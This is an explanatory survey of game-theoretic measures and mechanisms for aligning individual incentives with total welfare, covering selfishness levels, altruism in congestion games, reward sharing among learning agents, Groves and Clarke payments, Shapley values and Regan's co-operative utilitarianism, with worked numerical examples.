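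- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus a bonus b for the player who named it and minus b for the other. The best outcome is for both to name 100, but the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. The most tempting switch is to 99, which gains b − 1 and lowers the total by 2, so the level is (b − 1)/2.

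The public goods results agree with experiments, in which free riding increases with group size and decreases with the multiplier. The price of stability in that game is c for any number of players, so it doesn't reflect the effect of group size.

Apt and Schäfer prove that the two measures are unrelated by constructing a Prisoner's Dilemma with any given positive selfishness level and any given price of stability above 1. In the cost-sharing example, the price of stability is 1.82, nearly the worst possible for three players, but the selfishness level is only 0.01, because player 3 saves 0.0033 by leaving the shared link and raises the total cost by 0.33. If each player gives the total cost a weight of 0.01, sharing becomes an equilibrium, although using three private links remains one too.

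Adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change the selfishness level, but rescaling one player's payoffs can. If we multiply player 1's payoffs in the running game by k, the level is k/(2 − k) for k between 1 and 2, which grows without limit as k approaches 2. Above 2, welfare is highest when player 1 defects alone, and the only player who can gain by deviating is player 2, who gains 1 by defecting too. At k = 10, that deviation would lower the total from 90 to 11, so the level is 1/79. Rescaling doesn't change either player's incentives, so a low selfishness level can mean that the chosen welfare function is maximised by something close to what the more heavily weighted player wants anyway.

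### Why Cournot competition has an infinite level

Take the earlier example of two firms with free production and a price of 12 − Q, where Q is total output. Counting only the firms' profits as welfare, the best total output is 6, which gives a total profit of 36. Suppose the firms produce 3 each, and one of them raises its output by a small amount δ. Its own profit changes by

(3 + δ)(6 − δ) − 18 = 3δ − δ²,

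while total profit falls by δ². The appeal factor is 3/δ − 1, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

When total profit is at its maximum, a tiny change in a firm's output has almost no effect on it, but the firm's own profit still rises with its output. A firm that puts any positive weight on its own profit therefore gains from a small enough increase, no matter how much it also cares about the total. This is true of at least one firm however they divide the output of 6.

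If each firm cares only about total profit, it puts no extra weight on its own profit and the temptation disappears. Every division of a total output of 6 is then an equilibrium. No finite λ achieves this, because each firm still puts some extra weight on its own profit.

An infinite selfishness level does not mean that partial concern achieves little. The equilibrium output with a given λ is 12(1 + λ)/(1.5 + 2λ), which leads to these results:

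| Weight on total profit, λ | Total output | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 | 6.86 | 35.27 |
| 10 | 6.14 | 35.98 |
| Only total profit counts | 6 | 36 |

With λ = 1, the firms already earn about 98% of the highest possible profit, but the level is infinite because the definition requires the exact maximum. If the firms could produce only whole units, the smallest possible increase would be δ = 1 and the level would be 2. Conversely, the level of the Traveler's Dilemma would be infinite if players could undercut each other by arbitrarily small amounts.

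### Whether more concern for others always helps

*Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004) adds a share β of the other player's payoff to each player's own. Zizzo proves that in any finite two-player game, if β is large enough, though no more than 1, the outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium, and both players then value it at least as much as any other outcome. To deter a given switch away from this outcome, β must be at least the deviator's gain divided by the other player's loss. In the running game, this gives the earlier threshold of one half.

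Zizzo calls this a harmony transformation because it raises the game's "harmony", the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the cells of the table. In the running game, setting β = 1/2 raises the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. Zizzo reports that harmony predicted cooperation rates in several experiments, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.96 depending on the games and the definition of cooperation.

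Harmony is a poor guide to incentives, though, because it also reflects payoff terms that depend only on the opponent's action. If an outsider pays each player in the running game 10 whenever the other defects, as in an earlier example, the correlation rises to 0.93, but each player still gains exactly as much from defecting. Harmony may predict what people do because they respond to more than their own payoffs, or because they treat harmonious games as coordination problems, one of the explanations Zizzo considers.

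According to *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), more altruism can have the opposite effect in some Prisoner's Dilemmas: if defecting gains less against a cooperator than against a defector, low altruism sustains cooperation and high altruism triggers defection. This pattern fits a mixed equilibrium but is misleading as a description of incentives. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 8, mutual defection pays 4, and a lone defector gets 9 while the cooperator gets 0. If each player adds β times the other's payoff to their own, cooperating is a best response to a cooperator when β is at least 1/8 and to a defector when β is at least 4/5. Between these values, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and so is a mixture in which each player cooperates with probability

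(4 − 5β)/(3 + 3β).

This probability falls from 1 to 0 as β rises, but it is also how likely the other player must be to cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. At β = 1/2, a one-third chance is enough. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, a higher β makes cooperation more attractive whatever strategy the other player uses.

Altruists can still do harm when they share a population with selfish people. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) examines when adding altruists lowers welfare in equilibrium, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is one of its cases. For example, let random pairs from a large population play the game above with 6 instead of 4 for mutual defection. If everyone is selfish, all defect and get 6. Now suppose 40% are altruists who choose whatever raises the average payoff, and they all cooperate. The average is only 5.6, because a cooperator and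 a defector together get 9 whereas two defectors get 12. Yet no altruist wants to change back. With so many other cooperators to meet, one more cooperator raises the average slightly. The altruists have to make up more than 60% of the population before their cooperation improves on universal defection. (There is also an equilibrium in which the altruists defect like everyone else.)

This cannot happen in the running game, where one cooperator and one defector together get 9 and two defectors get only 2. Each additional cooperator raises the average payoff, however many players already cooperate.

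### Altruists who stay in a bad equilibrium

An altruist may reject a switch that would help them but hurt others, even if it is the first step towards a better outcome for everyone. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies players who minimise (1 − θ) times their own cost plus θ times the total cost, so θ = 0 is complete selfishness and θ = 1 is complete altruism.

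In cost-sharing games, altruism can make the worst equilibrium more expensive. Suppose n players share a facility that costs K, although one that costs 1 would serve them equally well. A player who switches alone saves K/n − 1 but raises the total cost by 1, because the others still have to pay for the old facility. If each player gives weight θ to the total cost and 1 − θ to their own, nobody switches alone when K ≤ n/(1 − θ). With two players, this equilibrium can cost up to twice the optimum if they are selfish (θ = 0) and up to 20 times the optimum if θ = 0.9. If they are completely altruistic, there is no limit. Chen and colleagues prove that n/(1 − θ) is the exact worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost when everyone is equally altruistic.

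For congestion games with straight-line costs, they confirm an earlier result that the price of anarchy is (5 + 4θ)/(2 + θ), which rises from 2.5 to 3 as θ goes from 0 to 1. Bilò cites the result as (5 − γ)/(2 − γ), where each player puts weight γ on the other players' costs and 1 − γ on their own. The two formulas agree, with θ = 1 corresponding to γ = 1/2.

A small example reaches the ratio of 3. Drivers 1, 2 and 3 each have their own A road and B road. With x cars, an A road takes 2x minutes and a B road takes x minutes. Each driver can use their own two roads or take a detour over both other drivers' A roads and the next driver's B road, with driver 1 coming after driver 3.

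If all three use their own roads, each trip takes 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If all three make the detour, every A road carries two cars, so each trip takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes and the total is 27. A driver who then returns to their own roads saves 1 minute, but the other two lose a net 1 minute between them. The total stays at 27, so a complete altruist has no reason to switch. Selfish drivers save time by using their own roads whatever the others do, so they reach the best total of 9 minutes, while complete altruists can remain at 27.

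The formula describes the worst equilibrium of the worst possible game, so it doesn't imply that altruism usually makes traffic slower. Bilò finds that the best equilibrium improves as players go from selfishness to giving everyone's costs equal weight, with the price of stability falling from 1.58 to 1. It reaches 1 because the outcome with the lowest total cost is then an equilibrium.

The effect of altruism also depends on the structure of the game. If every driver picks a single road from the same list, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as θ rises. It also falls with altruism when there are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on traffic. In games where players choose resources with diminishing returns, Chen and colleagues find that the price of anarchy stays at 2 for any mixture of altruism and selfishness.

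Concern that differs from person to person can do more damage. Bilò lets each driver care about some drivers more than others, but about nobody more than themselves. The price of anarchy for straight-line costs then rises to 17/3, or about 5.7. If one driver's concern for another is not mutual, there may be no pure equilibrium. When drivers care more about others than about themselves, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. For instance, a driver who completely ignores their own travel time has no reason to leave a very slow road that nobody else uses.

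*Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson and Paccagnan, 2024) attributes the inefficiency of altruistic congestion games to the equilibrium condition, which only rules out improvements that one driver could make by moving alone.

### When all effects run through payoffs

Ray and Vohra (2018), in *Games of Love and Hate*, reach a much more optimistic result for games in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and on the other players' payoffs, but not directly on the others' actions. Parents who care how happy their children are, but not how they spend their time, are an example. Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal, whether the players like or dislike each other's success.

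The theorem has two main conditions. First, each player's payoff must respond continuously to the other players' payoffs. Second, the system must be coherent, which roughly means that each combination of actions determines exactly one set of payoffs and that feedback between payoffs can't grow without limit. The same must hold for the smaller games that result from fixing some players' payoffs.

A simple case shows why even envy does no harm. Suppose each of two players has a personal result that depends only on their own action, and their payoff is this result minus half the other's payoff. Solving the two equations gives

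player 1's payoff = (4/3) × (player 1's result − ½ × player 2's result),

and the same formula with the roles reversed for player 2. In equilibrium, both players make their personal results as high as possible. Any alternative lowers the results by some amounts a and b. Player 1 is no worse off only if a is at most half of b, and player 2 only if b is at most half of a. Both can be true only if a and b are zero, so no alternative makes one player better off without hurting the other.

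The general proof first shows that a switch benefits a player exactly when it would benefit them with everyone else's payoffs held fixed. It then assumes that some equilibrium is not Pareto optimal and derives the same kind of contradiction in a game with fewer players. Repeating this step leads to a one-player game, where the contradiction is obvious.

The Prisoner's Dilemma can be written in this form, because a player's own action and the other's payoff are enough to identify the cell of the table. But any such version violates one of the conditions. Suppose both players in the running game have the same continuous payoff function, and let c(v) be a cooperator's payoff when the other player gets v. The table requires c(6) = 6. A player does worse by cooperating against a defector than by defecting, so by the first step of the proof, c(1) is less than 1. Coherence also requires c(v) to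 be greater than v when v is very negative. Since c is continuous, c(z) = z for some z below 1. If both players cooperate, (6, 6) and (z, z) are then both possible payoffs, so the game is not coherent.

Ray and Vohra's theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the results on altruistic drivers, because drivers still delay each other directly even when they are altruistic. A Pareto optimal outcome also doesn't necessarily maximise total welfare. Ray and Vohra don't suggest that the games their theorem covers are common.

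### How much of their reward players can keep

Even if an outcome that maximises welfare is an equilibrium, players may settle on a different equilibrium. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, therefore look for the largest share of their rewards that players can keep while cooperation is dominant, meaning that it is each player's best choice whatever the others do. They call this share the self-interest level. Each player divides the rest of their rewards equally among the others, as in the contracts described earlier.

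In the running game, the limit is 2/3 against a cooperator, as found earlier, and 8/9 against a defector. The self-interest level is the lower of the two, 2/3, so the stricter requirement makes no difference. It does make a difference in the game that pays 8 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. There, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if each player keeps at most 8/9, but cooperation is dominant only if each keeps less than 5/9.

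Players can keep more of their reward if they share only with those whose actions affect them. Suppose three players each gain 1 by defecting, and a cooperator gives 3 to the next player in a circle. If each player divides the shared part equally between the other two, they must keep less than 3/5 of their reward. If each shares only with the player who can help them, they can keep up to 3/4. The advantage disappears when a cooperator's gift is split equally between the other two, because each player then depends on both of the others.

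Willis and colleagues later estimated self-interest levels for Markov games, in which play lasts many steps and actions change the environment. These games are too complex to solve by hand, so they first trained agents on their own rewards and then gradually increased reward sharing. Their estimate is the largest share of their own rewards that agents could keep before the total reward became statistically worse than the best measured.

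In Commons Harvest, the apple-picking environment, the estimate for seven agents was between 0.29 and 0.33. The average total reward was 295 when agents kept 0.33 of their rewards and 540 when they kept 0.29. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, the estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29. With a full team reward, each agent would keep 1/7, or about 0.14, so cooperation did not require complete sharing in either environment. An agent that keeps 0.29 still values its own reward 2.5 times as much as each other agent's. After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent cleaned the river full time and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples.

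Agents trained at the estimated level also did better than agents trained on the full team reward. The experimenters suggest that a larger personal stake makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions help. The estimates are rough because they come from five training runs per environment and a small set of possible shares. They also depend on prior training, since agents that had not first learned to be selfish could cooperate while keeping somewhat more of their own reward.

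A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma by the experimenters' definition. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so eating green ones is better in the long run even for a selfish agent. Agents trained in the full group from the start ate mostly red ones, but agents that began training alone, with others added one at a time, learned to eat green ones without any reward sharing. Sharing rewards slightly lowered their total reward.

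## Payments and payoff rules that align each player with total welfare

Reward sharing makes players care about the total by weakening their stake in their own payoff. An organiser with money to spend can instead keep that stake intact and pay each player the sum of the other players' payoffs, so that a selfish player maximises the total. With a small addition, this works even if the organiser has to ask the players for their payoffs.

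### Groves payments

Suppose a group has to choose one option, and each person i values each option x at vᵢ(x) in money. Everyone reports their values, truthfully or not. The organiser picks the option with the highest total reported value and pays each person the sum of the others' reported values for that option.

Person i's payoff is vᵢ(x) plus the others' reported values. The organiser maximises the same sum, but with person i's report in place of vᵢ. If person i reports truthfully, the organiser therefore maximises person i's payoff, and a false report cannot increase it, whatever the others report. If everyone is truthful, each person's payoff equals total welfare.

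Take a project that is worth 5, −3 and −1 to three people. The total is 1, so the project goes ahead.

| | Value of the project | Payment received | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | −3 − 1 = −4 | 1 |
| Person 2 | −3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 |
| Person 3 | −1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Without payments, person 2 could stop the project by claiming a loss of 10, but with them, person 2 would give up a final payoff of 1 by doing so. The drawback is that someone outside the group has to fund the payments, which add up to 2 here. With n people, the payments always add up to (n − 1) times total welfare.

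Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, devised payments of this kind for a conglomerate whose units interact only through decisions at head office, such as how to allocate a scarce resource. A manager might exaggerate to get more of it. Under Groves's scheme, each manager receives their own unit's profit plus the profit head office expects the other units to make, based on all the managers' messages, minus a fixed charge. Groves proved that truthful messages and optimal decisions are then an equilibrium if the units face independent circumstances, even when head office can't tell whether its information is accurate.

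Groves compared these payments with ordinary profit-sharing. If all profits go to head office first, paying each manager any positive share of the total also produces team behaviour, and head office needs less information. But one manager's bad decision lowers everyone's pay. Under Groves's payments, a manager's pay depends on the other managers' messages but not on how well those managers run their units.

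### Clarke's version and the budget

The organiser can subtract from person i's payment any amount hᵢ that depends only on the others' reports. Because hᵢ is an opponent-only term, it changes the budget but not incentives. Edward Clarke's version sets hᵢ to the highest total the others could have had if the organiser had ignored person i.

In the example, the other two would drop the project without person 1, so h₁ = 0. Without person 2 the project would go ahead and be worth 4 to the others, and without person 3 it would be worth 2. Subtracting 0, 4 and 2 from the payments in the table leaves −4, 0 and 0. Person 1 pays 4 and the others neither pay nor receive anything, which leaves the three people with 1, −3 and −1. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes this as a rule under which people who change the decision pay the net value that everyone else placed on the alternative. A sealed-bid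 auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid follows the same principle, since the runner-up would get the item if the winner were absent.

Clarke's version never runs a deficit, because the others can't get more from the chosen option than from the one that is best for them. It leaves a surplus, which is 4 in this example, and returning that money to the group can give people a reason to misreport. If the three people split it equally, person 2 could report −3.9 instead of −3. The project would still go ahead, but person 1 would pay 4.9, and person 2's share would rise by 0.3.

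No choice of the hᵢ balances the budget in every case. Suppose two people each value a project at either 1 or −1. Total welfare W is 2 if both values are 1 and 0 otherwise. The payments add up to W − h₁ − h₂, where h₁ depends only on person 2's value and h₂ only on person 1's. If this total were zero in all four cases, raising person 1's value from −1 to 1 would change W by the same amount whatever person 2's value is. But it raises W by 2 when person 2's value is 1 and by 0 when it is −1.

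If the organiser knows the payoffs and can see what the players do, the players don't need to report their payoffs. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, Clarke's rule fines a defector for the harm to the other player, which is 6 if the other cooperates and 8 if the other defects. Both players then cooperate and nobody pays. The earlier fine of just over 3 was also enough, but the organiser had to know how much defectors gain to set it.

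### Why a team cannot simply share its output

Profit-sharing works in Groves's model because the managers care only about money. Teams whose members also bear a private cost of effort are harder to motivate. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no rule for dividing such a team's output can make efficient effort an equilibrium. The result rests on these premises:

- There are at least two members, and each cares about their pay minus the cost of their own effort.
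- Pay can depend only on total output, because nobody can observe the others' efforts.
- The members' pay always adds up to exactly the team's output.
- Output and effort costs change smoothly with effort, more effort always raises output, and the efficient plan requires some effort from everyone.

At the efficient plan, a little more effort from any member would add as much to output as it costs that member. So a member who slacks just enough to lower output by a small amount ε saves about ε in effort. To deter this, the member's pay must fall by at least about ε when output falls by ε. But nobody can tell from the drop in output who slacked, so every member's pay must fall by that much, or about nε in total for n members. Since total pay equals output, it can fall by only ε, which is a contradiction when n is 2 or more.

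Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the full proof. Border points out that a quicker proof, which differentiates the sharing rule, does not rule out sharing rules with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The argument above rules out those as well.

For example, suppose two partners with efforts a₁ and a₂ produce a₁ + a₂, and effort aᵢ costs partner i aᵢ²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each gets half of what their effort adds, so each chooses an effort of ½. Output falls to 1 and the total cost to ¼, so the surplus falls to 0.75.

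Holmström's remedy is to add an outsider who breaks the budget by keeping whatever output is not paid to the partners. Suppose the outsider pays each partner 0.8 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. A partner who slacks at all loses 0.8 and saves effort worth at most 0.5, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. The outsider earns 0.4, which the partners could recover by selling the position in advance. Both partners doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since reaching the target alone would take effort worth 2. Holmström concludes that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships.

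Relaxing the premises can restore efficiency without an outsider. In Rasmusen's *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987), a "massacre" contract punishes all but one member when output is low. The spared member can collect the fines, so the budget balances, and the gamble deters slacking because members dislike risk. *How to share it out* (2017) drops the premise that pay depends only on output and obtains efficient effort by ranking the partners' efforts. In Cvitanić and Georgiadis's *Achieving Efficiency in Dynamic Contribution Games*, members work on a project until their cumulative effort completes it, and a budget-balanced mechanism makes efficient effort an equilibrium.

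### Balancing the budget over time

In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) study groups that make a series of decisions while their members keep learning new private information. They start with a "team mechanism" that, in every period, pays each member the sum of the others' payoffs. This gives everyone a reason to be truthful throughout, but, like Groves payments, it runs a deficit.

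Balancing the budget is harder when people report in turn. Suppose A and B each value a project at 2 or −1, with equal probability and independently of each other. A reports first, and B hears that report before giving one. The project should go ahead unless both values are −1.

Each person could pay the other according to the effect of the other's report. B would pay A the value that B expects from the decision given A's report, and A would pay B the value that A reported for the option chosen. B then has a reason to be truthful, but A doesn't. If A's value is 2 and A reports it, the project is certain to go ahead and A must pay B 2. A expects a final payoff of 0.5 from telling the truth and 2.5 from reporting −1.

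Athey and Segal's solution is to pay people only for the *change* that their latest report makes to what the others can expect. Before anyone reports, B's expected value from the decision is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 if A reports 2, so A pays B 0.25, and it rises to 1 if A reports −1, so B pays A 0.25. B's report is treated the same way:

| A's report | B's report | Change in A's expected value | Payment for B's report |
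|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or −1 | 0 | None |
| −1 | 2 | From −0.5 to −1 | B pays A 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | From −0.5 to 0 | A pays B 0.5 |

If B is truthful, the payments for B's report average zero whatever A reported, so A cannot gain by influencing them. If A's value is 2, A now expects 1.75 from telling the truth and 1.25 from lying. Every payment goes from one person to the other, so the budget balances. In larger groups, the other members split each payment equally.

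This method requires each person's information to be independent of the others'. A's incentive to report truthfully also depends on B being truthful, whereas a Groves payment makes truthful reporting A's best choice whatever the others report. Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, proposes an alternative that aims to be more robust.

### Marginal contributions as payoffs

Clarke's payments left the three people in the example with 1, −3 and −1. Each number is total welfare, 1, minus the best total the others could have reached alone, which was 0, 4 and 2 respectively. A designer who programs the players can give each one this difference directly as its payoff, without money or reports.

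Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, describe the standard construction. The designer chooses a baseline action bᵢ for each agent, such as being switched off, and sets

Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The subtracted term is an opponent-only term, so W is an exact potential and every welfare maximiser is an equilibrium. (Brown and colleagues show that this can break down if one agent loses information about another.)

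Other equilibria may be much worse. Suppose two sensors each watch one area, and welfare is the total value of the areas that at least one sensor watches. Sensor 1 can watch area A, worth 10, or area B, worth 9. Sensor 2 can watch area A or area C, worth 1. Each sensor's baseline is being switched off.

| Welfare; payoffs | Sensor 2 watches A | Sensor 2 watches C |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 watches A | 10; 0, 0 | 11; 10, 1 |
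| Sensor 1 watches B | 19; 9, 10 | 10; 9, 1 |

The best outcome, with a welfare of 19, is an equilibrium. The outcome with a welfare of 11 is also an equilibrium, because either sensor would lose 1 by switching alone.

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that no equilibrium can have less than half the highest possible welfare under these conditions:

- Welfare is submodular, meaning that a contribution adds less when others have already contributed more.
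- Extra contributions never lower welfare.
- Each player's payoff is at least their marginal contribution.
- The payoffs add up to no more than welfare.

To see why, let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome, and suppose every player could do their part in both at once. The resulting welfare would be at least W(s*). By submodularity, it would exceed W(s) by at most the sum of what each player's part in s* would add if the others kept to s. Each player's contribution to this sum is at most the payoff they would get by switching to their part in s*, which is at most their current payoff because s is an equilibrium. The current payoffs add up to at most W(s), so W(s*) ≤ 2W(s).

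One half is the best possible guarantee, since Chen and colleagues give a two-player example where total welfare is 1 at an equilibrium and 2 at the optimum. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016) note in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* that if extra contributions can lower welfare, the guarantee holds only up to an additive term. The guarantee is also weaker when players receive less than their marginal contribution. According to *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013), if each player receives at least a fraction γ of that contribution, every equilibrium reaches at least γ/(γ + 1) of the optimum, or one third for γ = ½.

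Designers can do better in particular problems. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) considers payoffs that depend on an area's value and the number of agents there. In covering problems like the sensor example, the best such rule guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%, at every equilibrium.

### Shapley values and the cost of a balanced budget

When both sensors watch A, welfare is 10 but both payoffs are zero. This gap doesn't matter if the payoffs are only numbers in a program, but if they are shares of real revenue, 10 units are left over, and a partnership may insist on distributing them.

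The Shapley value always divides the total welfare among the players. Each player's share is the amount by which their arrival raises welfare, averaged over all the orders in which the players could arrive one at a time. For the sensors, this splits each area's value equally among those watching it. Sensor 2 then gets 5 from sharing A but only 1 from C, which removes the bad equilibrium and leaves only the best one.

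If area B is worth 4 instead of 9, the best outcome still has sensor 1 on B and sensor 2 on A, for a welfare of 14. But under the Shapley value, sensor 1 prefers the 5 it gets from sharing A to the 4 it gets from B, so the only equilibrium has both sensors on A, for a welfare of 10. Under marginal contributions, the best outcome is still an equilibrium, as is the one with a welfare of 11.

Monderer and Shapley studied a participation game in which each player either joins a group or stays out for a fixed payment. A rule divides the total value v(S) of the group S among its members. They proved that if the rule always distributes the whole value (a balanced budget), these games have exact potentials for every v if and only if the rule is the Shapley value.

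The reason is short. Set the payment for staying out to zero, and let P(S) be the potential when the members of S join, with P = 0 if nobody does. Each member's share must equal P(S) − P(S without that member), and the shares must add up to v(S). For a group with |S| members, this gives

|S| × P(S) = v(S) + Σᵢ P(S without i),

which determines P, and so the shares, for ever larger groups. With one sensor on area A, P is 10. With two, it is (10 + 10 + 10)/2 = 15, so each sensor gets 15 − 10 = 5, the equal split.

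*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) extends this kind of result to rules that need not balance the budget. In its model, agents choose among resources, and a rule at each resource divides its welfare among the users. The paper shows that the only rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game with given welfare functions, whatever resources and actions are available, are generalised weighted Shapley values. These allow unequal weights and let some agents take priority over others. The rule may apply the Shapley formula to a welfare function other than the real one, unless the budget must balance.

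Giving each agent its marginal contribution is also a rule in this family. In the sensor example, the equal split of area A gives each agent its marginal contribution to a function worth 10 for one sensor and 15 for two. All the rules in the family produce potential games or a close variant of them. This is surprising, since many games without a potential also have pure equilibria. But the theorem is about rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game, and a designer who knows exactly what the agents can do may find other rules that work.

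Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of balancing the budget. When agents receive their marginal contributions, the best equilibrium always maximises welfare. But for some submodular welfare functions, every budget-balanced weighted Shapley rule has some game in which the best equilibrium achieves only half the optimal welfare. Shapley values can also be slow to compute, because the number of marginal contributions to average may grow exponentially with the number of agents. A single marginal contribution takes only two evaluations of W.

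The Shapley value can lose its guarantee when the money to distribute is a fixed budget instead of the welfare itself. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that divides a budget B among people who contribute content at a private cost cᵢ. If it pays in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no pure equilibrium. If it instead pays each member of the group S the fraction of the total value v(S) that would disappear without them, times B, one always exists. A person gains by joining exactly when this raises

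v(S) × Πᵢ (1 − cᵢ/B),

where the product runs over everyone in S, so this function is an ordinal potential. If v is submodular, extra contributors never reduce it, and no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, every pure equilibrium has at least 47% of the value that the platform could have bought had it known all the costs. No deterministic payment rule that ignores the costs can guarantee more than half.

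### Participation and collusion

Some people may prefer to stay out even if truthful reporting is best for everyone who takes part. Clarke's rule leaves persons 2 and 3 with losses of 3 and 1, so they would rather have no arrangement that could approve the project. In the example with A and B, an A with a value of −1 expects to lose 0.25. Paying such people to take part can bring back the deficit. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends Clarke's idea to decisions over time when people's private information is independent. Each person's payoff reflects their marginal contribution, and nobody has a reason to leave, whatever has happened so far.

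Groups can also manipulate payments that no individual could. Suppose persons 2 and 3 both report −6. The organiser drops the project, and neither pays anything, because each one's report alone would have been enough to stop it. They avoid their losses, but the players as a whole lose a project with a positive total value. The original Groves payments are even more vulnerable. If persons 2 and 3 each add 100 to their reports, each receives 100 more from the organiser.

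Holmström's outsider has a similar temptation. If the partners narrowly miss the target, the outsider keeps almost 2 instead of 0.4, and so could profit by secretly paying one partner 1 to slack slightly. That partner would also gain, since the payment exceeds the lost bonus of 0.8.

Experiments suggest that collusion may not be the main practical problem. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes write in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* that the few existing laboratory studies generally found untruthful reporting under Groves payments but could not trace it to collusion.

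## Why players with one objective can still reach a poor outcome

Payments like Groves's are meant to make every player care about total welfare. Even if they work perfectly, the players can get stuck well below the maximum, as the two sensors did at a welfare of 11 when 19 was possible. Philosophers found the same problem in utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the best consequences overall.

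### Regan's two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. Each pair of choices has a number that measures how good the result is overall, so the two have the same goal.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

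According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if its consequences, in the circumstances, are at least as good as those of anything else the person could do. Whiff's circumstances include what Poof does. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff would lower the result from 6 to 0 by pushing, so Whiff acts rightly by not pushing. The same holds for Poof if Whiff doesn't push. Both can therefore do what act utilitarianism requires and still get 6 instead of the 10 they would get if both pushed.

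In game theory terms, people who all satisfy act utilitarianism are at a pure equilibrium of a team game. The best outcome of a team game is always an equilibrium, so it is *consistent* with everyone acting rightly. But there may also be worse equilibria, so everyone acting rightly does not *ensure* the best outcome. Regan thinks much of the confusion about act utilitarianism comes from failing to distinguish these two claims.

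The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill, who know this about each other, will choose the combination with the highest utility, which here is for both to push. Regan agrees that both should push but denies that act utilitarianism is what makes this obvious. If Poof does not push, for whatever reason, then under that theory Whiff should not push either.

An appeal to symmetry also fails. The argument is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so the theory must require the same act of both, and both pushing is better than neither pushing. Regan answers with a game that yields 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. The best outcome in this game requires two people in identical positions to act differently.

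### Act and rule utilitarianism as ways to play a team game

The economist John Harsanyi, who defended rule utilitarianism, described it and act utilitarianism as different ways of solving a decision problem. An act utilitarian takes other people's behaviour as given and picks the best act. Rule utilitarians each follow the rule that would have the best consequences if all of them followed it. In the button game that rule is to push, so two rule utilitarians get 10.

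The rule works badly when someone ignores it. If Poof is not going to push, Whiff must still push to follow the rule, and the result is 0 instead of the 6 they would get if neither pushed. Regan argues that the usual attempts to allow for such cases give up the guarantee of the best outcome when everyone follows the rule.

A rule that treats everyone alike can also fall short of the best total. In another of Regan's examples, 100 people can produce a benefit worth 110 units if at least 60 of them take part, and anyone who doesn't take part produces 1 unit separately. If nobody takes part, the total is 100 and no single person can raise it, so all 100 satisfy act utilitarianism. A rule that everyone should take part raises the total only to 110. If each person takes part with a probability of 70%, the average total is about 139. The maximum of 150 requires exactly 60 people to take part, so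 someone has to assign the roles.

Regan wants a theory to be *adaptable*, meaning that the people who follow it, however many there are, together produce the best consequences possible given what everyone else does. Regan proves that no theory can achieve this if it only specifies which acts people should perform. Suppose such a theory exists and neither person in the button game pushes. They can't both be following the theory, because together they could have got 10. So the theory must require at least one of them, say Whiff, to push when Poof doesn't. But if Whiff does that, they get 0. If Poof isn't following the theory, Whiff could have got 6 by not pushing, and if Poof is following it, the two could have got 10. Either way, the theory is not adaptable.

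Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore requires each person to identify the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how non-members behave. Two co-operators find each other and push. If Poof isn't a co-operator and won't push, Whiff doesn't push either, as *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains, and 6 is the best Whiff can achieve. But if neither pushes because neither looked for a partner, both violate the theory, even though each act is the best response to the other.

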